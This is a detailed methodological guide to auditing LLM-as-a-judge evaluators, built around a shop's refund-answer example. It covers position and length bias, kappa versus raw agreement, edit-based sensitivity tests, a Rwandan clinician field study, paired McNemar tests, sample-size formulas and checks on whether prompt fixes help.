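High test–retest reliability did not rule out position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on repeated runs. But its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a fair judge, the largest deviation in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a deviation of 12.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated by only 0.2 points.

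Norman and colleagues advise teams whose judge has a reliability above 0.95 to check that its position bias is below 10 points before calling it reliable. This limit seems generous, because a 10-point deviation means that one position wins 60% of the time, which is more than enough to decide a close comparison between two bots if the team runs only one order. There is also no reason to skip the check when reliability is lower.

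### Agreement with people

Raw agreement is especially misleading when most outputs are acceptable, as they usually are in a working product. Suppose staff label 1,000 answers to refund questions and find 950 acceptable. One judge passes everything, and another fails 60 answers, 30 of them wrongly. Both judges agree with staff on 950 answers, but the first catches none of the 50 unacceptable answers, while the second catches 30.

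| | Passes everything | Fails 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers passed | 950 of 950 | 920 of 950 |
| Unacceptable answers failed | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95% | 89.6% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.52 |

Both judges agree with the staff on 95% of answers, but only one caught any false deadlines. For the judge that fails 60 answers, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.896)/(1 − 0.896) = 0.52.

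Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half of the answers are acceptable, but 0.43 when 95% are. A difference in kappa between two datasets may therefore come from their mix of answers rather than from the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix in this way, so teams should report them as well.

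Norman and colleagues recommend using kappa as the main figure. In their study, raw agreement averaged 39 points above kappa on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Much of the MT-Bench gap probably comes from excluding human ties from raw agreement rather than from chance agreement.

A random sample also contains few bad answers when bad answers are rare. Of 200 refund answers, about 10 would be unacceptable. If the judge catches six of them, its specificity could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The shop could narrow this range by labeling thousands more answers, but writing bad answers on purpose would take less work.

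### Answers whose correct verdict is known

For the known-answer test, the team collects answers that the refund policy makes plainly right or wrong and counts how many of each the judge labels correctly. If the judge catches 45 of 50 wrong answers, the range for specificity narrows to about 79% to 96%. The test covers only errors the team thought of, so the team still needs the random sample.

An audit should give the judge the same context it has in production. The judges that Guerra and colleagues tested recognised correct answers far more often when they had a reference answer, so a known-answer test that includes one would overstate the performance of a judge that normally works without it.

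Test items with known answers can also distinguish between judges that look equally good when compared with human preferences. The table gives kappas for six of the 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues.

| Judge | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
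| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 |

All 21 judges fall within 14 points of one another on MT-Bench but are spread over 60 points on JudgeBench. In the full table, Llama drops 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. People disagree about which of two chat answers is better, so even an excellent judge can't get a high kappa on MT-Bench, and the differences between judges shrink.

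Norman and colleagues therefore recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels. This helps a team shortlist judges, but it can't replace the shop's own test, because no public benchmark contains the shop's refund policy.

### Labels that a simple rule can guess

A known-answer set can fail if the right and wrong answers differ in some way unrelated to correctness. Suppose the shop takes its right answers from staff emails and asks a language model to write the wrong ones. The judge could then score perfectly by recognising the model's style.

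Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how serious this problem can be. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and tested how often these could identify the preferred answer in a pair. In one dataset, where the labels depended only on how each text had been produced, the predictor was right 99.6% of the time. (Some of the researchers had built that dataset themselves.)

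They ran the same test on public datasets that researchers use to validate judges. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Surface features alone |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role of the answer in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role of the answer in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role of the answer in the pair | 54.7% |

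The paper's abstract gives this range for five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because it rates answers one at a time. RM-Bench comes closest to chance because its designers wrote each pair in three styles. RewardBench's attempt to control for length introduced a bias towards short answers. According to Chen and colleagues, its design keeps the better answers from being longer than the worse ones, and in the released data the shorter answer is better in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would beat chance.

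These results make 67% the baseline for agreement on MT-Bench, so a judge with 70% agreement has done barely better than a program that uses only surface features. They don't show that the labels are wrong, since a longer or tidier answer may really be better. They also don't show that good judges depend on surface features, because the judges in the study by Norman and colleagues agreed with 79% to 85% of the votes.

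The shop can calculate this baseline for its own labelled sample. If the rule "fail every answer longer than 80 words" matches the staff's labels on 85% of answers and the judge matches them on 88%, the sample gives little evidence that the judge checks the dates. The shop should then add short wrong answers and long right ones. It can also create each wrong answer by making one small edit to a right one, which keeps their lengths nearly equal.

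### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Such edits also show directly what the judge responds to. Chen and colleagues define two rates, where J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x and T(x) is the same text after an edit:

S = P[J(T(x)) = J(x)] for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

R = P[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)] for edits that change the correct verdict

A good judge has both rates near 1. A judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge whose verdict flips after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Each judge's two rates average 0.5, so a team should always report them separately.

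The experiment tested judges that assess whether a statement claims more than its evidence supports. Some harmful edits widened the scope of a claim, for example from one river basin to all of them. Others strengthened the claim by removing a hedge such as "may", deleting a condition or adding a word like "substantially". The harmless edits changed the formatting, tone or clause order.

One model wrote the edits, a model from another family checked them, and models from other families served as judges. Three people then labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited statements without knowing which was which. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of them agreed it had the intended effect, which left 246 of 288 harmful edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones.

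That human check caught a mistake that would have spoiled the test. The model that wrote the edits had padded some statements with supposedly harmless phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. Annotators judged that 67% of the padded statements in the first batch had changed in meaning. A filter for these phrases reduced the share to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether added detail changes a claim, so the researchers dropped both kinds of edit that lengthened a statement.

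The researchers converted each judge's graded scores into verdicts with a cut-off. They chose the cut-off for each judge so that S was at least 0.90.

| Judge | Harmless edits, verdict unchanged (S) | Harmful edits, verdict changed (R) | Agreement between repeated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 1.00 |
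| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.68 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | – |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. The last column again shows that repeatable grades are weak evidence of a good judge. Llama's grades were almost the same on a second run, yet it missed nine in ten harmful edits. Claude Haiku's grades varied the most between runs, but it caught more harmful edits than any other judge.

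S is high partly because the researchers chose the cut-offs to make it high. A looser cut-off would have raised R and lowered S. The finding is therefore that judges tuned to ignore harmless edits also ignore most harmful ones, not that judges are naturally steady. S also excludes longer versions of a statement, because of the disputed edits, so it doesn't cover length bias.

Other features of the study probably make R look lower than it would be in the shop. The judges are mostly small or cheap models, some of them graded so coarsely that a small drop in quality might not change the grade, and an overstated scientific claim is a subtler error than a wrong date. But the judges of research agents in the study by Wang and colleagues, which included stronger models, also missed about half of the planted errors. (The abstract of *A Judge Should Know What Changed* makes a further claim about how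 models respond when asked to be accurate, but the body of the paper says that the researchers have not measured this.)

On average, the judges detected 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that strengthened one. They detected 45% of the edits that turned a word like "some" into "all", 38% of the deleted conditions and only 21% of the removed hedges. A refund answer may similarly drop the condition that the boots must be unworn, or promise a refund that the shop only sometimes grants. If the shop tests its judge only with changed dates, it won't learn whether the judge detects these errors.

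A small version of the test for the shop could run as follows:

1. Take 100 answers that the judge passes and the staff also find acceptable.
2. Make a harmless version of each, for example by adding headings, and have a colleague confirm that it tells the customer the same thing.
3. Make a harmful version by changing one date, condition or promise.
4. Judge both versions, and judge the original again.
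5. Compare the share of passes in the three groups.

Suppose the judge passes 97 of the originals when it grades them again, 95 of the harmless versions and 35 of the harmful ones. Layout has little effect beyond ordinary noise, but the judge misses about a third of the errors. Starting with answers the judge passes also avoids a flaw in R, which counts any change of verdict, even from fail to pass when the answer got worse.

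Edits are also a better test of length bias than correlation, which can't separate length from quality, a limitation it shares with the regression for win rates. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and concluded that length bias has become a minor concern, at least with their prompt. But with about 2,400 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02, so 21 values this close to zero are suspicious and may reflect an error in the calculation.

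### A field test with Rwandan clinicians

Most of these studies use public benchmarks, but Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on a task that people might want to delegate to them. Community health workers in Rwanda had submitted questions they might ask a clinical support tool, and five language models and local clinicians had answered them. The study drew 524 of these questions, which it calls query-response pairs. Each had up to six answers, so there were about 3,000 answers to rate.

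Six Rwandan clinicians, in two groups of three, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Five LLM judges, given four examples of human scores, rated the same answers on the same criteria.

The clinicians received about $9.17 per answer. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive judge, cost 12.2 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, about 75 times less. At these prices, 3,000 answers would cost about $27,500 with clinicians and $370 with the judge.

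Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very probably within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

The standard is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares average scores. A judge that gives 4 to every answer would match clinicians who give 5 to half of them and 3 to the rest. On individual answers, the average kappa was only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.53 between two different judges and 0.90 between repeated runs of the same judge. A team that only repeated runs, or only compared judges with one another, would have thought these judges were much better than they were.

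The clinicians' agreement with one another was not high either, with an average kappa of 0.32 even after each pair had discussed every score on which they differed by more than a point. Clinicians who scored independently would probably have agreed less, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.32 may exaggerate how much worse the judges were than a second clinician.

All of the judges failed on the demographic bias criterion. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some of them. This is the same failure as the judge that passes every refund answer, and averaging over all 11 criteria would have hidden it. Combining judges into a panel didn't fix this. The best panel matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four, and even that may overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the panel's weights using the same human scores.

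The prompt instructed the judges not to let length affect their scores, but Claude and Gemini still favored longer answers more than the clinicians did. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Longer answers may well have been better, but if that explained the difference, the clinicians should have favored them as strongly.

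How closely the judges' scores matched the clinicians' also depended on the language. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, while GPT-OSS's were 0.13 points closer. A team that serves customers in several languages therefore needs to audit the judge in each one. More generally, Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results for separate slices of the data, along with tests for bias and a record of the procedure.

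The judges might have done better with more specific criteria. Williams and colleagues contrast their result with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-4.1 reportedly matched human experts on all 34 criteria assessed. In HealthBench, judges check whether an answer meets a specific requirement, such as naming the right dose, while in the Rwandan study they score a broad quality. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that specificity explains the different results, but the contrast is another reason to use specific checks in the shop's rubric.

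### Whether the human labels are good enough

Two of the five tests depend directly on human judgment, and the edit tests depend on it to sort the edits. Poor human labels can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

Reviewers may disagree because they are judging different things. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* uses the example of a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because everything in it is true, and another fails it because the citizen would miss the deadline. Someone has to decide what the answer is for and write that into the reviewers' instructions, because adding reviewers wouldn't settle the disagreement. The judge's rubric should contain the same rule.

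Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. If the shop's training material still gives last year's return period, all of its staff may agree on the wrong deadline. Reviewers can also have their own preferences. In the Rwandan study, answers written by clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of a higher score from fellow clinicians. The largest such effect for an LLM judge and its own model family was 1.66. The clinicians' answers may have been better in ways the LLM judges missed, but reviewers still shouldn't know who wrote an answer.

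Labellers should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled subjective material with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make them faster, but they increased their confidence and drew their labels towards the model's. The model then scored better when tested against those labels. In the shop, showing labellers the verdict first would make the judge's sensitivity and specificity look too high, and any correction based on them would be too small.

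The safest procedure is for two people to label each answer separately, with the judge's verdict and the bot's name hidden, and for a third to settle disagreements. The team should keep the original labels as well as the final ones. Williams and colleagues did not record how scores changed in discussion, so nobody can tell how much the clinicians disagreed at first. They also removed 18 cases that the clinicians couldn't resolve. This is reasonable when no correct verdict exists, but it makes the remaining set easier than the real work. Many studies report even less. According to Hindustan Times, more than half of 284 papers on long generated texts didn't report whether reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how disagreements were resolved.

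The number of people needed to label each answer depends on what the team wants to know. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive language. The usual three to five raters per example were often too few for a repeatable comparison of two models, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. But when the majority verdict was the standard, it was better to spend the budget on more examples with a few raters each.

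About 1,000 labels were often enough if the team struck a good balance between the number of answers and the number of people labeling each one. To check whether answers give the refund deadline stated in the policy, the shop could have two people label each of 500 answers. To find out whether customers like the new bot's tone, it would do better to ask ten people about each of 100 answers.

Once the labels are sound, the team may want to know whether the judge can replace the people who made them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this decision that needs only a modest number of labelled examples. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that person each match the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it does about as well as the people it would replace. In trials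 with six models, four prompting techniques and ten datasets, the models could sometimes replace people, depending on both the model and the prompt.

This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because it doesn't require the judge to match people better than they match one another. But if the comparison uses raw agreement, a judge that passes every answer can score higher than people do. Suppose 95% of refund answers are acceptable, and each staff member independently passes 95% of the acceptable answers and fails 80% of the unacceptable ones. Two staff members then agree on about 89% of answers, while each agrees with the judge on about 91%. On a sample with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers, the staff would agree with one another on about 79% and with that judge on only about 58%.

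## Testing a lightweight fix before adopting it

Suppose the shop finds in its audit that its judge passes more answers when they have headings, even though the headings add no information for the customer. Someone proposes a line for the judge's prompt that takes a minute to add: "Be strict about content and do not reward formatting." Before relying on it, the team has to test whether it removes the effect of the headings and whether it makes the judge worse in other ways.

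### Four sets of verdicts

The judged answers have to stay the same throughout the test. If the bots wrote new ones for each run, a change in the pass rate could come from the bots. The test then runs as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred answers from both bots, have staff label them, and freeze the set. It needs both bots because a judge's error rates can differ between the systems it judges, as Fiedler found.
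2. Make a plain copy and a copy with headings of every answer. One label covers both copies, since headings don't change the refund deadline.
3. Judge both copies with the current prompt and both with the new line, using the same judge version and settings. Mix the four kinds of call in random order, so that a change on the provider's side affects all of them.
4. Calculate how much the headings shift the pass rate under each prompt. The effect of the fix is the difference between the two shifts.

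In the invented results below, staff found 70% of the answers acceptable.

| | Plain copies passed | Copies with headings passed | Shift from headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Prompt with the new line | 62% | 72% | +10 points |

A team that judged only the copies with headings would see the pass rate fall from 80% to 72%, close to the staff's 70%, and conclude that the line had removed most of the problem. But the plain copies also lost 8 points. The line made the judge stricter about everything, and a bot that uses headings keeps its 10-point advantage:

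effect of the fix = (72 − 62) − (80 − 70) = 0

A line that worked might instead give 70% for the plain copies and 71% for the others, an effect of −9 points.

The team should report the shift that remains after the fix as well as how much the fix changed it, because a fix can overshoot. For example, going from +10 to −12 is a large change, but it leaves a bigger shift than before. It also helps to count the answers whose two copies get different verdicts, since opposite shifts on different answers can cancel out in the average. The reported shift has to be the total shift, because a fix can change how the judge responds without removing it. The warning against leftover scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues tried made the judge's response depend less on the size of the old score, but left the total shift in place.

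A difference between two shifts is less precise than a single shift because it combines the noise of four measurements. On 219 labelled compliance messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues estimated that the warning reduced the harm from a wrong label by 7.8 points (95% interval 1.8 to 13.7). For chain of thought, the estimate was 2.3 points (−4.1 to 8.2), so those data don't show whether it reduced the harm.

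### Less distortion and no loss of accuracy

A fix has to reduce the bias while keeping the judge's agreement with human labels about as high as before. Measuring bias alone isn't enough, because a useless judge can show none. For example, a judge that calls every pair a tie has no position bias, and one that fails every refund answer gives the same verdicts with or without headings.

A fix can reduce bias and still make the judge less accurate. On the 219 compliance messages, chain of thought seems to have slightly reduced the harm from a wrong label, but it lowered the judge's accuracy by 6 to 8 points, whether or not the prompt showed the label.

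Ties can also reduce a bias, but they leave fewer useful verdicts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with equivalent content, where one answer also had what looked like citations. The prompts ranged from a plain request for a preference to a strict version that required ties. Under the strict prompts, the commercial judges' preference for the answer with decorative citations fell to 0%, as intended. They still recognised plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time.

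According to the paper, the danger is in closer cases, where both answers reach the same correct result but one supports it more fully. A judge told to declare ties may miss that difference, and a test made up only of equal pairs and obvious errors wouldn't reveal this failure. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) also combines tests with no difference to find with tests of whether the judge is still useful. Its revised version withdraws an earlier claim that the judges' criterion had changed without any loss of resolution (the ability to tell better answers from worse ones).

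Some published tests report only the first outcome. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests several fixes on seven biases, with 500 items per bias. For three of the biases, the researchers built the items themselves and always gave the attractive feature, such as an invented citation, to the wrong answer. A judge that simply rejected the more impressive answer would do well on these items but badly on ordinary pairs, where the more impressive answer is often right. The main results don't include accuracy on unaltered pairs, so they can't rule out this possibility. By contrast, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports both sensitivity to 12 biases and the same judges' accuracy on the original data.

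### Counting repaired and spoiled verdicts

To check accuracy, the team could compare the share of correct verdicts before and after the fix. But the same answers went through both prompts, and a paired test makes use of that. McNemar's test, published in 1947, counts only the answers where one prompt was right and the other wrong. Let c be the number of verdicts that the fix repaired and b the number it spoiled. If the fix made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

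χ² = (|c − b| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of tools that detect machine-written reviews, uses this version when b + c is at least 25. For smaller totals, it uses an exact version, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven.

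Soumik's *Judging the Judges* reports these counts for its 400 MT-Bench pairs:

| Judge and fix | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in agreement | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, merged prompt | 69 | 23 | +11.5 points | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, merged prompt | 47 | 17 | +7.5 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, order swap | 31 | 12 | +4.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, order swap | 19 | 16 | +0.8 | 0.1 |
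| GPT-4o, merged prompt | 42 | 39 | +0.8 | 0.05 |

The paired test gives a p-value of 0.0003 for Flash's gain from the merged prompt, even though the separate 95% intervals overlap slightly (59–68% with the bare prompt and 67–76% with the merged prompt). The last two rows have the same net gain, but the two changes would affect a gate that acts on each verdict very differently, because GPT-4o's merged prompt introduced 39 new errors, more than twice as many as the order swap did for Gemini Pro.

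### How many labelled answers the test needs

The number depends on how many verdicts the fix repairs and spoils, not only on the net gain. If r is the share repaired and s the share spoiled, the team needs roughly

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r + s) / (r − s)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a true effect of this size four times in five. If a fix repairs 10% of verdicts and spoils 5%, N is 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 470.

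| Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 10 points | 110 |
| 6% | 1% | 5 points | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | 785 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1,960 |

Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases for detecting a 5-point difference, which is about right for the third row but not for the fourth. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect a gain of 4 to 5 points. The formula supports this if the fix changes about 8% to 13% of verdicts from wrong to right or from right to wrong. For GPT-4o and the merged prompt, 20% of verdicts changed in this way, so the smallest gain the study could reliably detect was about 6 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which uses the same relation to audit video benchmarks, notes that the detectable effect depends on the particular comparison, not only on the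 sample size.

Online calculators can underestimate the sample size needed for a paired comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example of two systems with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose results have a correlation of 0.30. The correct sample size is 1,028. If a user takes the output of any of three common tools and formulas for unpaired data and applies the usual adjustment for pairing, the result is 515, because the adjustment then covers only one system's variance.

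The team can also reduce labelling by running both prompts on unlabelled answers and having staff label only those whose verdict changed, since an answer that gets the same verdict from both prompts adds nothing to b or c. In the 470-answer example, that is about 70 labels. Staff should see those answers mixed with some unchanged ones, and without either verdict. These labels are enough to estimate the change in accuracy, but the team still needs a random labelled sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

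### What a null result from 100 answers shows

Suppose the team tests the new line on 100 answers, and it repairs nine verdicts and spoils six. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.61. This does not show that the line has no effect on accuracy, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 11.

If a fix changes 15 verdicts, at least 12 of the changes have to be repairs for the gain to be statistically significant. A fix whose true rates are 10% of verdicts repaired and 5% spoiled would reach that threshold only about one time in five. With this many changes, the true gain has to be about 11 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

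The 100 answers are enough to detect a large loss, and they make a loss of 10 points unlikely, but they can't show that a fix is harmless. Soumik asks readers to treat non-significant results at that sample size as "no evidence of effect" rather than "no effect".

### A margin for acceptable harm

To show that accuracy hasn't fallen, the team must set a margin, the largest loss it would accept, before seeing any results. It adopts the fix only if the 95% interval for the change in accuracy excludes any larger loss. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of models that write software tests, used a margin of ±2 points in this way. For an earlier experiment with no margin, the paper describes intervals that include zero as "no detectable incremental effect, not equivalence".

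The limit should depend on how much harm errors do. If the shop's judge checks 10,000 refund answers a month, a 2-point loss in accuracy means 200 more wrong verdicts. If passing an answer with a false deadline is worse than blocking a good answer, the team should set a separate, tighter limit for specificity.

The limit only needs to apply to drops in accuracy, because an improvement is no reason to reject a fix. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a judge can replace human annotators, passed a better model 98.4% of the time with its one-sided test. A two-sided version, which also fails a model for being better by more than the margin, passed it only 3.0% of the time.

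Ruling out a small loss of accuracy takes a large sample. If a fix corrects 3% of verdicts and makes another 3% wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the team would need about 1,180 answers for an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below 2 points. With 470 answers, it would have the same chance of ruling out a loss of a little over 3 points. Even with the larger sample, it would need to label only the verdicts that changed, about 70 of the 1,180.

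When a result is close to the tolerance, the team will be tempted to look for a more favourable analysis. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which tests designs for judge prompts, one upper bound was 0.02014 against a tolerance of 0.02. A sharper method gave 0.01830, which would have passed. The paper reports both and labels the second as a secondary analysis, so readers can see that the planned test narrowly failed.

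### Several fixes at once

If the shop tries five wordings and none has any real effect, there is about a 23% chance that at least one passes a 5% test by luck, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's procedure corrects for this. The shop sorts the five p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With p-values of 0.008, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first wording passes, because 0.02 is above 0.0125. The stricter threshold raises the number of answers needed from 470 to about 700, but the shop can test all five wordings on the same answers.

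Evaluators have to set the number of comparisons before testing. In Soumik's paired tests, Claude's gain from chain of thought remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven tests counted in one passage, but not after correcting for all 20 combinations of judge and fix.

Alternatively, the team can choose the best wording on one set of answers and test only that wording on another. The second set is needed because the winner of several noisy comparisons usually looks better than it is. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, the estimated difference between two prompt designs changed sign between the development data and the test data.

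### More answers, not more calls

Judging each answer ten times may not enlarge the effective sample. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judging 100 pairs a second time in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge. Ten calls per pair in that same order would have produced 1,000 verdicts with no more information than the first 100. A team that treated them as independent would get a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

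Repeated calls help more when outcomes vary between runs. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten samples per question rather than one lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using ten times as many questions instead would lower it to about 4.2.

The interval should therefore come from resampling the tasks. A script draws 470 tasks at random from the 470, with repeats allowed, and keeps every verdict for each drawn task, from all four conditions and all repeated calls. It then recalculates the effect of the fix. The script repeats the draw and the calculation 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

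Tasks can also come in groups. Kotawala examined the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps were too small to resolve with the benchmark, and the number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject. If the shop's 470 answers come from 50 basic questions in different wordings, it should resample the 50 questions.

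### Easy, close and high-harm cases

An overall gain can hide losses on the cases that matter most. On MT-Bench, order swap helped several judges overall, but they lost some correct verdicts on clear-cut pairs. The shop should report results separately for easy answers, close ones, and those where a wrong verdict does serious harm, such as answers that deny a refund for a dangerous product.

| Group | Answers | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
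|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 33 | 3 | +10 points |
| Close | 140 | 10 | 12 | −1 |
| High-harm | 60 | 2 | 10 | −13 |
| All | 500 | 45 | 25 | +4 |

The overall gain is statistically significant, but the judge now makes eight more errors on the 60 high-harm answers. A team that looked only at the last row would miss this and adopt the fix. If high-harm answers are rare in production, a random sample of 500 might contain only five or ten of them, so the team should deliberately add more and then weight each group by its share in production when calculating the total.

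Each group needs enough answers to support its own conclusion. *AltRA-Test* notes that the chance of passing in every group falls as the number of groups grows. It's better to choose two or three groups in advance than to keep dividing the data until one shows a problem. For the high-harm group, someone should also read every spoiled verdict, because even ten examples may reveal a common cause that can't be seen from a p-value.

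### Whether a fix carries over to another judge

Published results can suggest which fixes to try, but they often don't carry over. Yin and colleagues applied the same fixes to three recent judges, so their results can be compared across judges. One fix warned the judge about a named bias before it gave its verdict. Another had the judge criticise its own verdict for that bias and decide again. A third used the trained 8-billion-parameter bias detector by Yang, Bao and colleagues. The table gives the change from the standard prompt in percentage points. For position bias, this is the change in how often the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. For the other biases, it is the change in accuracy.

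| Fix and bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, invented authority | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 |
| Warning, position | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Warning, formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Self-criticism, position | +4.4 | −1.8 | +4.1 |
| Self-criticism, formatting | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
| Detector, length | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
| Detector, position | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |

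Warnings against fake citations helped all three judges a lot. The warning about formatting, which is closest to the shop's new line, helped none of them, although they were already right on 91% to 98% of those items. Overall, warnings improved results in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, made no difference in one and worsened results in seven, although the abstract describes the gains as consistent.

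The detector made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though its training data covered position bias. Self-criticism has the best record, with gains in 20 of the 21 combinations. Some of the small differences are probably noise. Claude's consistency after self-criticism was 91.8%, 91.2% and 92.6% in three tables that seem to describe the same procedure, so the 1.8-point loss from the warning is hard to interpret.

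There is also evidence that a fix can transfer to a new judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) statistically adjusts a judge's stated confidence to remove known biases. In repeat experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, the method had the lowest bias error on 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and bias. But these experiments started from Qwen's own confidence scores, so the result supports reusing the procedure rather than the first judge's settings.

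A fix that works on English answers also needs to be tested on Polish ones before the shop uses it on them. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study of five judges in 25 languages, in which agreement averaged only about 0.3 on a version of kappa for several raters and was lower still for languages with little training data.

A judge's verdicts can change when its model is updated to a new version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that the share of flipped verdicts was 12, 35 and 14 percentage points higher after updating Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges, respectively, than between repeated runs of one version. The paper proposes running a compatibility test on a small, fixed set of items before switching versions, and one of its tests used 48 items. The shop could include the fix in that test by judging the same items with and without it.

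### The case for skipping the test

Many teams would find this much testing excessive for one line in a prompt. They can add or delete the line in a minute, and testing delays an improvement that probably works. Yin and colleagues call their two prompt-based fixes "a drop-in improvement to any LLM-as-a-Judge pipeline", but they note in their limitations section that other model families need further study.

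The argument has some merit. If the judge only sorts answers for people to read, a slightly worse prompt does little harm, and waiting for 470 labels could do more harm than adopting it. Even a full test leaves some uncertainty, and the team should give some weight to what it already knows.

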